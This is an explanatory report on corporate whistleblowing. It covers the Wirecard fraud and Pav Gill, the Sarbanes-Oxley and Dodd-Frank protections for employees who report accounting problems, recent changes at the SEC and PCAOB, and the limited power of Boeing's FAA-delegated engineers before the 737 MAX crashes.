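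At this point Gill was in about as good a position as Cooper, with a credible outsider, written evidence and, at least at first, his boss's support. But he had no ally like Bobbitt. The findings leaked to the executives in Munich, who, by his account, ordered local managers to shut the inquiry down or turn it into a "gap-analysis", a much milder exercise comparing a company's procedures with what they ought to be. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, who later fled Germany as the company collapsed, took over the investigation.

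Wirecard then introduced an "anonymous" whistleblowing channel. Gill believes it was meant to identify other troublemakers, a view that also appears in Fraud Conference News' *The Power of the Small*. He described three to four months of intimidation, ending with an order to take a business trip to Jakarta from which he believed he would not return. He refused, and Wirecard forced him to resign.

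Much of this rests on Gill's word, but some of it has outside support. In *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation*, KPMG (2020) confirmed that Wirecard's compliance department received a whistleblower's report in spring 2018. KPMG also found that the first law firm to examine the allegations had worked without a complete set of accounting data and emails, and that a second firm could not fully make up for what was missing. KPMG did not name either firm.

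In October 2018, Gill's mother, Sokhbir Kaur, wrote to journalists under an alias and without his knowledge, according to Singapore Management University (2023). The *Financial Times* published its first article on the Singapore allegations on 30 January 2019. Wirecard later corrected some errors in its 2018 accounts, and its annual auditor, EY, did not object. The newspaper went on to report that three partner companies had supplied over half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and nearly all of its operating profit.

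The partners supposedly handled card payments for Wirecard in countries where it had no licence, and trustees supposedly held the resulting money in escrow accounts. On 31 October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board, the body that oversees management in a German company, hired KPMG to examine the allegations.

### Why KPMG doubted what EY had accepted

EY and KPMG had different jobs, but on the partner business they were looking at much of the same paper.

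| | EY (annual auditor) | KPMG (special auditor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An opinion on each year's accounts as a whole | Particular allegations, mostly about 2016 to 2018, with no opinion on the accounts |
| Right to information | German law obliges managers to give the annual auditor what it needs | The terms of its contract with the supervisory board |
| What it got on the partner business | Contracts, and confirmations from partners and trustees | The same kinds of document, mostly as electronic copies and some of them months late |
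| What it required | That the confirmations agreed with the accounts | A trail from the individual transactions to the money in the bank |
| Conclusion | Clean opinions up to the 2018 accounts | It could not say whether the revenue existed |

KPMG succeeded without better access than EY. If anything, EY had the stronger legal position, because it could demand information and withhold its opinion if it didn't get enough. KPMG asked for more information than EY did, and then reported that it hadn't received it. Wirecard's business partners would not cooperate fully, Wirecard kept postponing interviews with key staff, and its management never supplied the final letter KPMG wanted, vouching for the information management had provided.

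KPMG's mandate probably made this easier. An annual auditor has hundreds of things to check and usually starts by assuming that confirmations are genuine. KPMG began with a specific accusation that the revenue was fake, so a confirmation from one of the accused partners was plainly not enough. The accusation came from the press, which had begun looking into Wirecard's Asian accounts with Gill's documents. Gill had therefore told KPMG where to look, but only indirectly, and it took well over a year.

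EY had reasons to be more suspicious too, especially after the articles appeared. It carried out extra procedures on the Singapore allegations, but used the same incomplete data as the law firms. Going Concern's *German Investigator Can Confidently Prove EY Was Unbelievably Bad At Auditing Wirecard* reported that a special investigator for the German parliament's inquiry listed about 11 occasions on which EY failed to take steps that might have uncovered the fraud. EY had relied on the company's statements instead of going to neutral parties such as banks. The inquiry's 4,500-page final report also criticised EY heavily, according to the Daily Herald.

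In EY's defence, someone seems to have worked hard to deceive it. The Phnom Penh Post reported that prosecutors in Singapore charged the director of a trustee firm with falsifying letters about escrow balances of up to €177 million. KPMG, too, had found no significant discrepancies in its early analysis of more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, though it stressed that the work was unfinished.

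In *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), published on 28 April, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. KPMG had in fact been unable to establish whether about half of the company's revenue was real. A few days later Wirecard added that an annual audit had already verified the revenue, in effect using one outside reviewer to dismiss another. EY, Wirecard's annual auditor, had warned the company that KPMG's findings lacked context and might lead readers to the wrong conclusions, according to PYMNTS.

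The reassurance failed because anyone could read about the missing evidence in KPMG's public report. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing and filed for insolvency on 25 June, a little over two years after Rajah & Tann found the falsified invoices.

Gill's concern quickly reached people who could act on it, but some of them had an interest in the fraud. The decisions that mattered came 20 months after he left the company, from a supervisory board under pressure from the press and an annual auditor that had finally asked for better proof. He stayed anonymous until May 2021, and the Singapore Academy of Law's *Pav Gill More Than Just the Wirecard Whistleblower* noted that some employers were reluctant to hire a person known for exposing misconduct. He now runs a company that builds whistleblowing software.

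## Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act help employees who find accounting problems?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few weeks after WorldCom admitted that its profits were false. Most of the Act is about boards, executives and audit firms, but since it passed, problems that accountants find are more likely to reach someone who can act on them, and auditors seem to have become more willing to expose fraud. The Act has done much less for the careers of the accountants who find the problems.

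### What the Act gives an insider

Until 2002, managers usually picked the company's auditor and could fire one who annoyed them. Section 301 of the Act gave that power to the audit committee and created an anonymous channel for complaints to the committee. An employee whose boss is responsible for an accounting problem can therefore report it to the committee. If the employee goes to the auditor instead, the auditor at least reports to the committee rather than to the boss.

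Section 201 of the Act bars auditors from doing certain other work for a client, including valuations, legal work and the design of accounting systems. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so a dispute over the accounts put both fees at risk. An audit firm now has less income to lose if it takes an employee's concern seriously, although it can still lose the audit.

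Section 303 makes it illegal for executives and directors, or people acting on their orders, to coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. A junior accountant can cite it when a manager asks for a false explanation or a backdated document. But only the SEC can bring a civil case under this section, so the accountant can't sue over such an order.

Section 404 covers internal controls, which are the approvals, reconciliations and other checks that should keep errors out of the accounts. Managers must assess these controls every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the auditor must also test the controls and give a separate opinion. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, in every annual and quarterly report, that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious flaws in the controls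 and any fraud involving people with a significant role in running them.

Section 806 bans retaliation against employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate. The list doesn't name the outside auditor, so an accountant fired for talking to the audit partner would have to argue that the partner counts as working for the employer. This gap is odd, since WorldCom had reprimanded an employee after he or she talked to its outside auditor.

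Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. Before that, audit firms reviewed one another. PCAOB inspectors pick finished audits and check whether the auditors did enough work. An auditor who wants to spend another week on an employee's tip can therefore tell a reluctant partner that an inspector may ask about it.

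### From one accountant's doubt to a public disclosure

Section 404 is probably the most useful part of the Act for an employee who suspects an accounting problem, because the rules under it grade flaws in controls by severity, and more severe flaws are reported to more senior people. The definitions of the grades come from the PCAOB's auditing standard, and the SEC's rules for managers use nearly the same ones.

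| Stage | Test | Who learns of it | Who can stop it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | An employee thinks a check doesn't work | A supervisor, or whoever reads the complaints channel | The supervisor, by never recording it |
| Control deficiency | The control would not prevent or catch errors in time | Managers, and the auditor if the auditor finds it | The finance team, by deciding that another control covers the gap |
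| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but it deserves the attention of those overseeing the accounts | The auditor and the audit committee | The finance chief, by giving it a lower grade that the auditor accepts |
| Material weakness | A "reasonable possibility" that a material error would get through | The auditor and the audit committee | The finance chief, if the auditor accepts a lower grade, or managers who fix it before the year ends |
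| Public disclosure | The weakness still exists at the end of the year | Investors and the SEC | Nobody can lawfully stop it |

Suppose a company makes a pre-tax profit of $200 million a year. Auditors often start by treating an error of about 5% of that profit, or $10 million, as material. An accountant notices that one sales manager can both enter and approve manual changes to revenue, and finds a $300,000 entry with no paperwork. The manager says it was a mistake and that $300,000 is too small to matter to a company this size.

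The standard grades a flaw by how large an error it could let through and how likely that is, whether or not one has happened yet, so the manager's answer doesn't settle the grade. If $40 million of these entries pass through the manager's hands each quarter and nobody else checks them, the flaw may be a material weakness even if every entry so far is correct. The accountant only needs to show that nobody else checks the entries, which is much safer to say at work than that a figure is false or that someone committed fraud.

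The manager's best reply is that another control, such as the controller's monthly review of revenue, would catch the error. This is often true, but somebody then has to write down why the review is good enough, and the auditor can ask how closely the controller looks. A review that flags only revenue changes of more than $15 million wouldn't catch a $10 million error.

The thresholds also mean that a finance chief who might have ignored the accountant has to consider what will happen if the auditor finds the weakness first. Managers can't describe the company's controls as effective if even one material weakness remains at the end of the year. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) notes that an auditor who finds a material weakness that managers left out must tell the audit committee in writing and disclose the omission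 in the audit report.

The process is weakest at the start. Auditors don't have to search for every minor deficiency, so a problem that the supervisor never records may go no further unless the accountant uses the complaints channel. Investors also hear only about material weaknesses, not significant deficiencies, so the finance chief would much rather have a borderline problem classed as a significant deficiency. An auditor who insists on calling it a material weakness may lose the client.

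If managers find a material weakness in June and fix it by December, they may not have to report it in their year-end assessment. That could be the best result for the accountant, because the missing check is added without anyone having to explain it to investors.

### How often does the disclosure happen?

Managers and auditors almost never disagree in public about controls. The SEC found only two disagreements across every company and year for which it had both opinions. It wasn't surprised, because each side tells the other what it has discovered. But the low number could mean either that auditors win the arguments in private or that they give way, and the difference matters a great deal to an employee who disagrees with management.

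Rice and Weber's *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012) suggests that companies don't tell investors about many control weaknesses in time. The paper examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. In hindsight, all of them had a material weakness while the accounts were wrong, but only about a third had disclosed it at the time, and that share fell over the years. Some of the others may not have known about the problem, since a bad control is much easier to spot after it has let an error through.

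In a 2015 follow-up, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu found no sign that companies that had kept quiet about their controls suffered more. After a company corrected its accounts, lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were all more common if it had previously warned investors about its controls. A warning may give plaintiffs' lawyers evidence that managers knew about the problem. A finance chief who reads this research will not conclude that disclosure is the safe choice, which gives an accountant who finds a problem less leverage.

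### Did auditors and audit committees become better allies?

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009). They collected shareholder lawsuits against large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and kept 216 after screening out weak cases. For each case, they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the problem. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so these are alleged frauds.

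In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's board or management exposed the problem. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%, although finding false accounts is much closer to their job than to most employees' jobs.

The share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13% after the Act, which Dyck and colleagues took as a sign that the new protections had not encouraged people to come forward. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's from 5% to 10%.

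That last conclusion is less certain than the others. Employees' share of detections can fall simply because auditors detect more, and employees may have privately tipped off some of those auditors, which newspaper articles would not reveal. The data also cover only about two years after the Act. The rise in auditors' detections is hard to dismiss, but a new auditing standard on fraud and the collapse of Arthur Andersen came at almost the same time as the Act, and the data can't separate their effects from the Act's.

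Auditors who exposed a client's fraud in those years were more likely to lose that client. Half of them lost it by the end of the year or soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client committed a fraud that somebody else revealed.

The Act should have reduced this penalty by giving the audit committee control over hiring and firing the auditor, but later studies still find one. Ettredge, Heintz, Li and Scholz reported in 2011 that companies were more likely to dismiss an auditor who had given them a bad opinion on their controls. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices that reported more material weaknesses later grew more slowly than other offices. Badly run companies may change auditors more often anyway, which would explain some of the first result. It explains less of the second, because the slower-growing offices also failed to attract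 new clients, to whom they had never given a bad opinion.

Since the Act, audit committees seem more willing to support an auditor who stands firm. *Audit Committee Composition and Effectiveness* (Malik, 2014) describes an experiment that researchers ran before and after the Act. In the first version, committee members' support for the auditor in a dispute with managers often depended on the circumstances, such as whether the correction affected the annual or the quarterly accounts. In the later version, members who were qualified accountants consistently backed the auditor. In another experiment, directors with seats on several boards were less willing to accept a correction, apparently because they feared for their reputations.

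The committees in these experiments heard from an auditor, but an ordinary employee gets less attention. Khemakhem, Fontaine and colleagues (2021), in *Whistleblowing regulations and the role of audit committees*, interviewed committee members and auditors and found that the committees played no active part in whistleblowing and mostly relied on managers and internal audit to handle it. The study's legal setting is largely Canadian and its findings were not presented as general, but Canadian law expects much the same of these committees as American law does. If the findings are typical, a complaint an employee sends to the committee may go straight back to the people it concerns.

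Auditors see the complaints too. For *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, Kuang, Lee and Qin interviewed seven auditors in 2018 who had dealt with whistleblowing at a client. One partner said, "We check the logbook of our clients quarterly or semiannually." But the auditors generally didn't investigate complaints that had been raised only inside the company, partly because they expected managers to have filtered the information.

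Kuang and colleagues examined financial complaints that employees took to the government between 2004 and 2014. Companies facing a complaint paid higher audit fees whether or not it had merit, which suggests that the auditors did more work or charged for the extra risk. Auditors were more likely to give an adverse opinion on a company's controls only when the complaint turned out to be well founded, which suggests that they don't accept every complaint as true.

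Audit fees were already rising in the year before the employee took the complaint to the government, but the auditors' opinions on controls hadn't changed. Auditors appear to have known that something was wrong and to have waited until the government was involved before saying so in an opinion.

Internal complaints can still do some good. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied more than a million reports made through hotlines that NAVEX Global ran for over 900 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline one standard deviation more than average had about 7% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

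A board should therefore be careful about treating a large number of hotline reports as a sign of trouble. But the hotline may not fully explain the better results, because employees probably report more at companies that already treat them well. Many of the reports were also about personnel matters rather than accounting.

### What happens to the person who complains?

Employees who exposed frauds before and just after the Act often damaged their careers by doing so. Dyck and colleagues studied 27 cases in which an employee exposed the fraud. The employee stayed anonymous in about ten of them. In 82% of the rest, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. One of these employees, James Bingham of Xerox, would "never get a job in Corporate America again", according to his lawyer.

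Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was supposed to protect employees who report accounting problems. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 180 days, up from 90 under the original law. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can sue in federal court. An employee who wins can get the job back, with back pay and interest.

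Few employees won cases under the Act in its early years. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, published in 2007, the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that OSHA's investigators decided and 6.5% of the appeals to administrative judges. Kuang and colleagues cite OSHA figures for 2006 to 2016, when 20% of cases had a positive outcome and 66% were dismissed. Much of the difference is probably due to settlements, which OSHA counts as positive.

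Moberly found that many early cases failed on legal points, such as a missed deadline or an employer that the law didn't cover, so nobody decided whether the accounts were wrong. Congress fixed some of these problems in 2010. Kuang and colleagues present the dismissals as evidence that people often file frivolous claims. Some certainly do, including employees who expect to lose their jobs anyway and want legal protection, but a dismissal on a legal point doesn't show that the claim was frivolous.

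The Supreme Court later made one part of these cases easier for employees. Trevor Murray wrote research on commercial mortgage bonds for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his research in their favour. UBS fired him in February 2012, shortly after giving him a strong performance review. A jury found for him in 2017 and he won about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been asked to decide whether UBS intended to retaliate.

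In *Murray v. UBS Securities*, decided in February 2024, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that employees don't have to prove that their employer intended to retaliate. They have to show that their report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This matters a lot because managers rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining.

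Murray's own case continued after the ruling. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, by two votes to one. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether Murray's report "tended to affect" UBS's decision to fire him, and the majority thought this test was too easy to meet. It ordered a new trial, 13 years after the firing. An accountant deciding whether to report a problem might reasonably give more weight to that delay than to the legal principle.

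### Can compliance and audit staff go to the SEC instead?

Money seems to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under an older law, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% elsewhere. The share of suits that were frivolous was no higher in healthcare. The researchers proposed similar rewards for reporting corporate fraud in general.

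The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a program that pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects when penalties exceed $1 million. But employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit usually can't collect an award for what they learn at work, because finding problems is already their job. Companies had also worried that these employees would save their best findings for the SEC.

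Audit and compliance staff can qualify under three exceptions. The first applies if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. The second applies if they reasonably believe that the company's conduct will obstruct an investigation. The third applies once 120 days have passed since they reported the problem to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor.

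The 120-day rule gives an internal auditor some leverage. The finance chief has good reason to deal with a finding promptly, knowing that the auditor can report it to the SEC after four months and may be paid for doing so. In 2014 the SEC made its first award to an employee with audit and compliance duties, paying more than $300,000 after the company had done nothing for 120 days. In 2015 a compliance officer received about $1.5 million under the exception for preventing financial harm.

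But those four months can be risky for the employee. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, complained to senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. He hadn't told the SEC. He sued under Dodd-Frank, which offers double back pay, direct access to a federal court and at least six years to sue. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank's protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Somers had also missed the 180-day deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley.

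Internal auditors are supposed to raise problems inside the company first, and the SEC's whistleblower award rules mostly require this. But the law protects them better if they report to the SEC. An auditor who knows the rules can write to the SEC on the same day they report internally, because the stronger protection doesn't depend on qualifying for an award. The company will probably see that as disloyal if it finds out, and a federal agency is then involved in a problem that the finance chief might have fixed in a week.

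### Did the Act mostly buy paperwork?

Critics have complained about the cost of section 404 since it took effect. In 2019, the SEC estimated that the auditor's tests cost $210,000 per company per year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 at 98 companies that had recently lost their exemption from the tests. These sums are small for a very large company, but smaller companies pay more in proportion to their size. Staff also have to document controls and collect signatures, which leaves them less time to look for problems.

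In 2024, fewer than 6% of companies exempt from the tests had them done voluntarily. Managers make that choice, and the auditor would be testing the managers' work, so the low rate is weaker evidence that the tests have little value than it would be if investors chose.

A better challenge comes from 2020, when the SEC stopped requiring the auditor's tests for a group of companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue. A 2024 working paper by McCallen and colleagues compared them with similar companies that still needed the tests, and found no significant difference afterwards in the quality of their accounts or in how often managers disclosed material weaknesses. The critics may well be right about such companies. Their accounts are often simple, and some of the habits they learned from the tests may have lasted for a while.

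The evidence on the other side covers larger companies too. A 2011 review by SEC staff concluded that auditors' tests had generally led companies to disclose flaws that managers hadn't reported before. Between 2021 and 2024, about 5% of the largest companies reported weak controls in a typical year, compared with 42% of the smallest category, which is exempt from the tests. Size explains much of that gap, because a company with three finance staff can't easily have different people enter and approve each payment.

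How long the problems last may be more revealing. Among companies that reported weak controls in 2024, 69% of those in the smallest category had done so for four years running, compared with 11% of the largest. Disclosing a material weakness doesn't oblige a company to fix it, and many small companies don't. An accountant at one of them could persuade the company to report a problem as a material weakness every year, and the same sales manager could still be approving the same entries.

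The paperwork helps employees with little power, because the written grade, the reason for it and the executive's signature leave a record that a manager can't easily deny later. The objection to the paperwork is still partly right, since it is tedious for everyone else. A study of corrected accounts won't show the benefit if the company fixes the problem early.

### What is left of it in 2026

The SEC proposed in May 2026 to exempt another 1,596 companies from the auditor's tests, about 60% of those that still need them. Only companies that have reported to the SEC for at least five years and have more than $2 billion of shares held by the public would have to pay for the tests. The largest category of companies now starts at $700 million. The SEC argues that the companies getting relief under the whole plan make up only about 6% of the market by value, and that analysts and the press would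 still watch the larger ones.

In a letter opposing the plan, Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, pointed out that the five-year condition would exempt some very large companies. One is GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric and has about 75,000 employees and $144 billion of publicly held shares. It already has its controls tested every year. Audit firms also object, but they have more than $400 million in fees at stake, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026).

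The audit regulator, the PCAOB, has also lost some of its independence. The SEC removed four of its five board members early in 2026, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). The SEC also cut the board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner from one of the four largest audit firms. In *A New Day at the PCAOB*, the law firm Gunderson Dettmer predicted looser enforcement and fewer new standards. In August the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

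The PCAOB is still working. In November it revoked the registrations of 97 audit firms, the largest group it has ever removed at once (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). Its standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Inspection results for the six largest firms improved this year (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*), but either better audits or gentler inspections could explain the improvement.

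A separate proposal would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members would lose work, asked the SEC in September to reject it (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). If both proposals were adopted, a company could spend its first five years on the stock market with no internal auditors and no outside test of its controls. The outside auditor would still examine the accounts, and the audit committee would still have to take complaints. But if an accountant noticed the sales manager approving their own entries, the finance chief would decide how serious the problem was, and no auditor would be required to give a second opinion.

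## Why did the regulator's representatives inside Boeing have so little power?

More than a thousand Boeing employees spend part of their time acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which authorises them to approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. This arrangement is called delegated certification, and the employees are called unit members. They can refuse to approve a design that breaks the FAA's rules, which gives them more power than most internal auditors have.

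Several unit members knew about serious problems with Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found no evidence that any of these members told the FAA.

### Why Boeing's employees do the FAA's work

The FAA delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers because it has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the people who understand a new part best usually work for the company that designed it. Regulators in other countries delegate for similar reasons, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

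Despite this delegation, American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That record makes it hard to argue that delegation always leads to disaster, but it doesn't prove that delegation is safe, because pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve some of the credit.

The current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from a 2005 rule, and Boeing joined it in 2009. The FAA used to deal directly with individual engineers at the manufacturer. Under ODA, it authorises the company, which runs a unit of its own employees according to an FAA-approved manual. The FAA mostly checks whether the unit is working properly, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) calls "systems oversight". Boeing gained most of the control over who joined its unit and who supervised them. In 2020, Congress tried to take back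 some of that control.

| | Older system | ODA at Boeing, from 2009 | After the 2020 reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the representative? | The FAA | Mostly Boeing | The FAA must approve each one |
| Who oversees the representative's findings? | The FAA, directly | Boeing's unit, while the FAA checks the system | Boeing's unit, with FAA advisers in direct contact |
| Who pays and promotes the representative? | The manufacturer | Boeing | Boeing |

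The FAA had intended to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. On the 737 MAX it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA also had few people to oversee this work. In early 2021, its office responsible for Boeing had 25 engineers and technical project managers for about 1,500 Boeing engineers, or roughly one for every 60. A unit member with a vague worry would have had to compete with many others for an FAA engineer's attention.

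### Two bosses, one salary

When unit members make a finding for the FAA, they are legally separate from Boeing and must act independently of it. The rest of the time, they may work as Boeing engineers on Boeing's deadlines. The FAA can suspend Boeing's authority to approve aircraft, but it can't give unit members a pay rise or protect them from a bad performance review.

Richard Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee about the pressure he faced at another manufacturer, GE Aviation, where he led part of the ODA unit. He found 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new aircraft engine, and GE had to resolve them before it could add the engine to its production approval. Kucera said his supervisor threatened to fire him for endangering the schedule. GE then put him on a "coaching plan" and warned him that he could lose his job if his performance didn't improve.

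In May 2021 Kucera asked whether he would "own" the inspection plan for a different engine, and his supervisor said yes. Kucera objected because he would be judging the engine for the FAA while also being responsible for getting it through the inspections on time.

This is mostly Kucera's side of the story, although he gave the committee a copy of the coaching plan. A manager could reasonably want a senior engineer to point out defects before the formal inspection. But if an inspector's performance review gets worse whenever an engine fails inspection, GE has given the inspector a reason to pass it.

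A company can also weaken a unit member without making threats. According to Kucera, GE had only one unit member doing these inspections at its Prague factory, and gave that person so much other work that they had little time left for the FAA's.

### What the FAA didn't hear about the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and their size and position affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

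Boeing knew by 2012 that pilots might struggle with MCAS. In a flight simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee identified four unit members who knew about the test result, and found no evidence that any of them reported it to the FAA.

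In June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A unit member agreed with the plan, so the FAA's own representative was not just staying silent about a risk but helping Boeing attract less of the FAA's attention.

Other unit members raised concerns about two problems that contributed to the crashes more than two years later. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", meaning a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor. In 2016 a unit member questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing colleagues dismissed these concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and the unit member didn't take them to the FAA.

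The aircraft also had an alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It didn't work on most of the MAX fleet, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft after learning this. One unit member knew about the problem in 2017 and 2018 and didn't tell the FAA.

The rules gave these engineers little help in raising concerns. A unit member's job was to decide whether a design complied with the FAA's regulations. Nothing required them to report a safety concern if the design complied, and the committee acknowledged that some of the failures to report concerns broke no rule. The 2016 concern therefore stayed among Boeing colleagues, much as it would have if the person raising it had not been an FAA representative.

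The alert was easier to challenge under the rules than MCAS. The FAA's acting head later said that Boeing had to deliver aircraft with a working alert because it was part of the approved design. But after the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review which found that Boeing's handling of MCAS, including what it had told the agency, complied with the regulations. A unit member who had taken the 2016 concern to the FAA might have received the same answer.

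FAA officials also lacked information that would have helped them understand such a concern. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

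### Going directly to the top, and then to the FAA

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, was not a member of the unit, but he worried about exhausted workers and rushed production. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". At a meeting in July he said that the military would stop production in such conditions. By his account, he was told that the military "is not a profit-making organization".

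Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, spoke to one of its lawyers, and then wrote to every member of the board in February 2019. The board never replied, and the second crash happened less than three weeks later. He and his lawyers then sent three letters to the head of the FAA, three to the National Transportation Safety Board and one to the Secretary of Transportation. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview, and did so only after members of Congress pressed for it in public.

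Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that Pierson had "raised some good concerns" and that the company had added quality checks. He also confirmed that Boeing hadn't slowed production when Pierson first complained. The House committee found no evidence that the specific problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. But a regulator can't know that before investigating, and a former senior manager with a detailed complaint about the factory should have been able to get a meeting without help from Congress.

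### How much pressure did unit members feel?

In November 2016, as the FAA was finishing its certification of the MAX, Boeing surveyed members of its ODA unit. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who responded, 39% (roughly 200) had perceived undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had encountered it more than once. The survey also found that 29% of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

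The survey's respondents may not represent Boeing's whole unit, which probably had well over 520 members. People under pressure may have been keener than their colleagues to respond, or more afraid to. The survey measured perceived pressure, not whether anyone had approved a bad design. In their comments, some respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over the two roles rather than threats.

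When a member of Congress asked Muilenburg about the 39%, he pointed out that 97% understood the process for reporting undue pressure. That didn't answer the question. Many of the people who knew how to report pressure were still worried about what would happen if they did.

Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, gave a fuller defence, saying that Boeing regularly trained managers on how to treat unit members and audited the results, and that the FAA had reviewed these measures and agreed with them. If so, unit members would have had even less reason to expect help from the FAA.

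The FAA later alleged that Boeing managers outside the ODA unit had put undue pressure on unit members between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both crashes. It also alleged that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers who didn't hold approved ODA positions. It proposed a penalty of $1,066,655 over how Boeing had organised its program.

### When the FAA overruled its own specialists

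Even if a unit member persuaded an FAA engineer, FAA managers could still overrule that engineer. The House committee found cases in which senior managers sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts, including one about the cables that control the MAX's rudder and another about lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner, a larger Boeing airliner.

Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee about a dispute over the 787's lithium-ion battery. An FAA engineer had warned managers that without a fireproof enclosure, the battery could cause an uncontrolled and catastrophic fire. The FAA certified the aircraft without one. In January 2013 it grounded the 787 after batteries caught fire, and according to Collins it then required a containment box like the one its engineer had proposed.

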